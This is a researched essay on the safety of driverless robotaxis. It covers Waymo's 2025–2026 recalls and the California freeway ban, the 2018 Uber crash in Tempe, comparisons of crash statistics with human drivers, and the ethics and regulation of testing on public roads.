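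In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the repair had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the districts' published counts include about 25 violations before the end of November 2025 and only a handful later, so NHTSA probably has reports from other places or counts incidents differently. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

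Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, and the period includes the summer holidays, but by early November schools had been open again for roughly 12 weeks. At the previous autumn's rate of 12 citations in seven weeks, Waymo would have received about 20 in those 12 weeks. If police and school districts are still watching as closely as they were, the cars have almost certainly improved. That improvement would have come months after the update that Waymo presented as the fix.

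Soon after the NTSB began its separate investigation in January, Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. He expected the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to publish its final report.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, starting with the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The first incidents described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in Phoenix in April 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

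On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News about a frightening ride that month in which his car sped up in a construction zone with lights and police in view. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

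The company told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't name the other hazards, but one might be a lorry braking hard in the open lane. If the software gives the lorry a large penalty and the cones a small one, it may treat a gap between the cones as a safe way out, even with workers further along. More training on pictures of cones would not correct that weighting. The company's explanation doesn't establish how many of the cars had recognised the closure and entered anyway.

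The June repair dealt with both possibilities. Waymo says the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures and give remote staff more ability to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. (Press reports generally date the return to July.)

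The problem came back in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article about Waymo's November filings, reports that between 1 October and 6 November eight cars entered freeway lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Kelety (2026) of the Associated Press describes the two incidents that California's DMV cited. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway police conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it.

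Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November. Three days later, three more of its cars drove into construction zones marked with cones, and the company added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. The 6 November limits may have failed because a company can only keep its cars away from closures it knows about. If a road crew closed a lane ten minutes ago, or in a different place from the plan, the car has to recognise the closure itself.

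The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. The agency called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The order covers both driverless testing and passenger service. It stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then took its driverless service off freeways in its other markets. It can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

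Limiting the order to freeways suited this failure better than suspending the whole permit, as the DMV did to Cruise in 2023. It removed the cars from the roads where they were endangering workers and let their city service continue. The same failure may also occur on city streets, which have closed lanes too, but a car has much more time to stop at city speeds.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the entries into closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. But eleven entries in about 40 days, in a service limited to five metropolitan areas, do not look isolated. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the eleven entries were independent, they would show only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in four such entries ends in a collision.

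### Hand signals and flood water

The other November recall followed a collision in May. A Waymo correctly stopped when an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled it to, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the space ahead was clear, the car drove off without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software didn't reliably continue to follow an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view, Tiền Phong reports. The company said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault.

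People understand without much thought that an officer's order to stop still applies when a bus blocks their view of the officer. Software needs a rule for how long the order lasts. If the order expires too soon, the car may move into crossing traffic, and if it never expires, the car could wait indefinitely after the officer has left. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The rule Waymo chose is not available, and the update has not been in service long enough to judge the result.

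The flooding recall began with one empty car in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. On a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car off the road.

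The car slowed down, which is usually a sensible response to uncertainty, but it still drove into the water. Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain that same day, using weather information and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In May it also paused service in Texas and Georgia because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first limits were not enough. By October the company said it had fixed the problem.

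### A child near a school

A Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, may have responded well once the danger appeared. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, the empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned onto the next street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before hitting her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. The preliminary account doesn't give the speed at impact.

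Waymo says the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, School Bus Fleet reports. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it was the normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those circumstances, including whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared, and whether it obeyed the posted speed limits.

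The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. Small differences in speed matter a lot at this range. Suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Speed before braking | Result |
|---|---|
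| 17 mph | Hits the child at about 11 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits the child at about 4 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops 2.5 metres short |

The distance and response time are invented, so the table doesn't reconstruct the crash, but it shows why a regulator would look beyond how quickly the car braked. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time would expect a child to come out from between stopped vehicles, even before seeing one.

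### The same software in every car

Any developer would have buses, roadworks and floods on a list of hazards before launch, even though a given car encounters them rarely per mile. The recall reports also suggest that detection was often not the main problem. At the school buses, the flood and the officer's junction, the cars detected what mattered and slowed or stopped, but then did the wrong thing. In construction zones, Waymo allowed that either detection or the car's response could have failed. A monitor that only flags unfamiliar scenes would therefore have been of limited use, because the software may not classify a stopped bus as unfamiliar.

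Identical software makes such mistakes cluster. The recall reports for school buses, flooding and construction zones each list the defect as present in 100% of the covered cars. Five Waymos entered construction zones on one day in April, seven did in May, and three entered the same closure in November. If seven human drivers each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of misreading a closure, the chance that all seven would misread it would be one in a billion trillion. When one Waymo misreads a closure, the next one to arrive in similar conditions will probably do the same. The construction zone report doesn't include the number of Waymos that handled these closures correctly, so the size of this effect can only be inferred.

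A shared fault should in principle be easier to contain. When one car enters a closed lane, the company could direct every other car away from that freeway within minutes. Waymo's report on the May incursions gives no times of day, so it is unclear whether all seven cars had entered before anyone could react. Shared software also speeds up repairs. Waymo updated its whole fleet in about two weeks after both the school-bus and construction faults. But a software update can also spread a new fault across the fleet, as the August 2025 release did.

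### Trouble that doesn't lead to a recall

Recalls cover only the failures that a company or regulator treats as safety defects. GSMinfo's Ukrainian article *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises *Fast Company*'s review of hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. San Francisco's bus drivers had logged more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the city's emergency department was recording dozens of incidents a month. Police in Austin described cars that failed to recognise funeral processions or drove into areas the police had closed. Officers there had learned to knock on an empty car's window to make it call for support.

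Missy Cummings, the George Mason professor who called for regulation of remote assistance, estimated that each of these delays takes about 20 minutes to resolve. At that rate, 30 incidents a month would take ten hours. Much of that time is lost by police, bus drivers and emergency workers rather than by Waymo. San Francisco now uses electronic fences to keep robotaxis away from large events, and the mayor's office considers the cars good in normal conditions but unreliable in unusual ones. These records are cited second-hand and describe complaints rather than tested findings, but they come from three cities and from people with no obvious reason to coordinate.

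### Other companies

Most of the cases in this record involve Waymo, partly because it has the largest driverless service in the United States and its recall reports include dates and causes. Cruise had a much smaller fleet, but the most serious case involved one of its cars, which dragged a woman in San Francisco. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A company with few known failures may therefore be safer, or it may have driven less or disclosed less.

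Tesla is now the important comparison with Waymo. It had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since the service began in Austin in mid-2025. That claim does not rule out errors like Waymo's school-bus violations and its November entries into closed freeway lanes, which caused no injuries either.

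A serious fault can also go unnoticed for longer in a small fleet. If 42 cars each drove 100 miles a day, a fault that appeared once in 1.2 million miles, the rate of Waymo's school-bus citations, would take about nine and a half months to appear on average. With 1,500 cars, it would take eight days. Most of Tesla's growth came in the second half of 2026, so its first year of service could have revealed only fairly common faults.

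The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a car built for driverless service, one day after it launched in Austin. An investigation opened that early can't draw on a long service record, and opening one doesn't establish that the car has a defect. According to the same article, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all claim their technology is safer than human drivers.

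Counts of recalls or violations don't show which company handles rare situations best unless we also know how often each company's cars encounter those situations. Ten violations in 100,000 encounters with school buses would be a better record than one violation in 1,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. If every operator provided this figure, the agency could compare how they handle a situation that all of them will face.

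## Is it acceptable to finish testing on public roads?

Waymo found the faults in how its cars handled school buses and construction zones only after the cars had begun carrying passengers. The passengers had chosen to ride, but the children getting off those buses and the crews working on the freeways had not agreed to take part, and they bore some of the risk until Waymo found and repaired the faults. Any developer will impose some risk on other road users without their consent, because simulation and test driving can't reveal every rare danger in advance.

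### Why companies go ahead

In its August 2026 post, Waymo argues that a system "only truly matures when it is solely responsible for the driving task". A safety driver may take over just before a mistake, so nobody learns what the car would have done. Some failures can't occur with a driver on board. During the San Francisco power cut, safety drivers would have driven through the dark junctions, so the backlog of requests to remote staff would not have blocked any streets.

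This is a good argument for some driverless testing, but it doesn't show how soon a company should start. Supervised driving can reveal the more common faults first, with less danger.

Companies also argue that if their cars are already safer than human drivers, more people will die if deployment is delayed. Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. That estimate depends on how the company compares its cars with human drivers.

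### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

The newest comparison, on Waymo's safety website, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark is the rate of police-recorded crashes for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

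| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles crossing at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
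| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Although there were only three serious crashes, the difference is too large to be luck. If the human crash rate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods from papers in a peer-reviewed journal, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. It publishes the underlying data so that others can check the results.

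A smaller study from outside the company also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and had submitted the paper to a journal but not yet published it there. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each crash description and counted only crashes for which they thought a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles for a useful result.

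The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets is therefore strong, but it doesn't extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could make the comparison only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

### The cost of waiting

Waymo also cites a RAND model to argue against waiting for perfect cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It found that allowing them earlier could prevent more harm overall.

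A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose human drivers in some region would cause 1,000 deaths a year. If automated cars do a share $s_t$ of the driving in year $t$, and their death rate is lower by a fraction $e_t$, they prevent

$$1{,}000 \times s_t \times e_t$$

deaths that year. With early release, the cars start out 10% safer and improve by 8 percentage points a year, until they are 90% safer in year 11. Their share of the driving grows by 2 points a year. With late release, cars that are already 90% safer arrive in year 11, and their share grows at the same rate.

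| Assumption | Deaths prevented in 20 years, early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 3,430 | 990 |
| Early cars start with twice the human death rate, then improve to 90% safer by year 11 | 2,940 | 990 |
| A notorious crash in the early cars' third year leads to a ban for the other 17 years | 25 | 990 |

Early release does better in the basic case mainly because it gives the cars a head start. In year 11, cars released early do 22% of the driving, compared with 2% for cars released late. Late release would catch up only if its better cars spread about three and a half times as fast.

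The second row shows an ethical problem with counting only total deaths. Early release still leads to far fewer deaths overall, but in its first six years the cars cause 154 more deaths than human drivers would have. Those people would die, without having been asked, so that others could be safer later.

The ban in the third row is an extreme assumption, but Teoh and colleagues point out that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes. A company that releases too early can therefore delay the benefits it promises.

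Waymo's measured safety advantage over human drivers is much larger than 10%, so waiting for its cars to become perfect would probably lead to more deaths. A company with no driverless record can't use this argument, because it would have to assume that its cars are safer than human drivers, which is what the testing is supposed to establish.

### What an average can hide

A lower crash rate can coexist with new dangers. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people over some distance, ten of whom use wheelchairs. Robotaxis driving the same distance injure only 200, but 30 of them use wheelchairs because the software often fails to recognise the chairs. Injuries have fallen by 80% overall and tripled for one group. (This example is invented.)

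The real-world data are too sparse to rule out such a problem for every group. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. This estimate is based on only three crashes, so Waymo's true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures, which cover five times the mileage, are more reassuring and show 86% fewer cyclist injuries. The two studies also measure different things, since the IIHS included crashes that hurt nobody.

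*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks at the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected at the human rate, but nearly half of Waymo's. In most of these, the Waymo was probably in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The driver behind is usually at fault, though a car that brakes unexpectedly may contribute.

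Other failures don't appear in crash statistics. When a Waymo passes a school bus and no child is in the way, the company's injury rate improves slightly, because the car has driven further without hurting anyone. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman argues that dashboards of overall safety figures can work as public relations, playing down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. His objection is a good reason not to treat the injury figures as an answer to complaints about school buses or blocked ambulances, though it doesn't make those figures wrong.

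Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected, so a fleet no safer than people would have had a one in three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, about six fatal crashes would be expected at the same rate. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

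### Which human driver?

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026), which advocates safer streets, calls the human safety bar "way too low". Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard. But Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill.

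Waymo argues that comparing its cars with the average driver shows how they change the present situation, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A rough calculation suggests that its cars would also have a lower injury rate than careful drivers. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes while driving 10% of the miles. Careful drivers would then cause the other half over 90% of the miles, so their injury rate would be about 56% of the average. Waymo's rate is 18% of the average, which would be about two thirds lower than that of careful drivers.

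Critics cited by Infobae also object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with older cars driven by people, so much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance. Compared with all human drivers, the reduction was only slightly larger, at 92%.

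Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because some of its cars are empty. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. But an airbag inflates whether or not the car is occupied, and crashes that set one off fell by 82% too, so empty cars can explain only part of the improvement.

### Risk without consent

People on public roads have always had to accept some risk from strangers, including learner drivers, without being asked, so the lack of individual consent can't settle whether testing there is acceptable. A commercial trial differs in who gains from it. A company that releases its cars sooner gets revenue, data and a lead over its competitors, while a person hit by one of those cars may never have used the service. The company can be made to pay for some of the harm, but compensation can't reverse a death.

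Medical researchers normally need informed consent from everyone in a trial, which a city could never collect from everyone who crosses its streets. But American rules allow some trials of emergency treatment on patients who can't consent, if the researchers consult the community and publicise the trial beforehand. A city could hold hearings before a company's cars arrive, require the company to explain what might go wrong, and have the power to refuse the tests. People who opposed the tests would still bear the risk, so the city would also need to limit that risk.

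If Waymo's figures are right, a pedestrian who never consented to sharing the road with its cars is now safer because of them. This weakens the fairness objection considerably in cities where the cars have a long record. The objection is strongest at the start of a programme, when nobody can show that bystanders will benefit.

### The death in Tempe

Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, was at that early stage in 2018. Each car had a human operator who was supposed to protect other road users. The main account of what went wrong is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

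At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo fitted with Uber's unfinished driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit, dry road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her and tracked her the whole time, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
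|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round |
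| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |

The changes of classification were dangerous because each one made the software discard the object's past positions. It kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It then assumed that the object was either standing still or had a typical goal, such as following its lane. If the software had kept the earlier positions, it might have predicted where the person was going even without settling on a classification.

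Uber had also built a delay into emergency braking. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than a set limit, the software waited one second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

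Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In simulations of 20 variations of her movement, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

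The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked only afterwards. The woman died at the scene. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

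The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department and no manager dedicated to the safety of road tests. It had reduced the operators in each car from two to one. It banned phones and pointed a camera at the operator, but rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. They also found that Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs contributed to the crash.

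The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. People tend to stop watching a machine that nearly always works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency, so better software can make a supervised test more dangerous. Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the operator misses one in 100 of these emergencies. That leaves one uncaught failure every 100,000 miles. If an improved version needs intervention once every 10,000 miles, but its less attentive operator misses one emergency in five, there is an uncaught failure every 50,000 miles, twice as often.

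### What changed after the crash

Uber closed its Tempe operation. It put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. The NTSB considered these changes a start and asked Uber to finish setting up a proper safety management system.

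The Uber death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, AZPM reports, and it forced other companies to slow down their programmes. Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, stressed at the hearing that the lessons did not concern Uber alone, according to Transport Topics. The board recommended that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing on public roads and assess whether each report included enough safeguards. It also wanted Arizona to have experts examine each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a permit. However, the NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, and federal testing rules have remained light.

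### Starting small

A company can limit the harm from unknown faults by starting with few cars, low speeds and a small area. Suppose a new release has a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles and injures somebody one time in ten, and that engineers need ten days to fix it after the first report. A hundred cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would encounter the fault about once more during those ten days. A fleet of 4,000 would encounter it 40 times and injure about four people.

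Low speeds help as well, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Delaying full release by starting with a small fleet also leads to few additional deaths, since a small fleet couldn't have prevented many crashes anyway.

Expanding in stages does less to make the risk fair, because residents of the first cities bear it on behalf of everyone who benefits later. Small stages also reveal only common faults, and success at one stage is limited evidence of success at the next. Waymo says its safety performance held up as it expanded into airports and the unfamiliar streets of Atlanta, which is encouraging for surface streets. But Waymo launched its freeway service after years of city driving and still had to stop it twice within about a year.

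### Review before the driver leaves

An independent review would address the complaint that a company with money at stake judges its own readiness. In Tempe, a competent reviewer could have learned from documents and interviews alone that there was no safety manager, that the recordings went unwatched and that emergency braking was disabled. A review is less likely to find an unexpected interaction, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations.

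The objection that reviews cause deaths by delaying safer cars is weak for a new service. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, is as safe as Waymo's, which has about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers. A three-month review would keep the fleet from driving 900,000 miles, leading to roughly 0.2 additional serious crashes. Holding back a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week for the same period would lead to about ten. A regulator could therefore require a full review before a company first removes its safety drivers, and shorter reviews for later updates that change little.

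### Agreeing when to stop

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers often set limits for when to halt it. A city and a robotaxi company could do the same for road testing, so that nobody has to decide under commercial pressure whether an incident was isolated. They should base the limits on warning signs, such as cars entering closed lanes, so that testing can stop before anyone dies.

Suppose the parties would tolerate an average of one such entry a month and agree to stop freeway service after four in any month. A fleet that averaged one entry would stop needlessly in about 2% of months, while a fleet that averaged six would stop in about 85%. For the worst failures, such as driving on after hitting a person, a single case should be enough to stop service. A rule like that would catch a new kind of harm even when the average looked excellent.

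Such rules need better data than the United States collects. Infobae reports that Harkey, the president of the IIHS, warned that the current system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place. A regulator would need those figures to adjust the limits for fleet size.

Stopping a safe fleet can also cause harm, because its passengers may switch to more dangerous cars. Based on Waymo's figures, grounding all its cars for two weeks would lead to about two more serious crashes, so a rule should stop only the kind of driving that has gone wrong. A limit of four entries into closed lanes might have taken Waymo off freeways before three of its cars drove into the construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November 2026, because at least four such entries had already happened that autumn. Waymo could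 not have cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes as a reason to avoid that pause, because the comparison excludes freeways.
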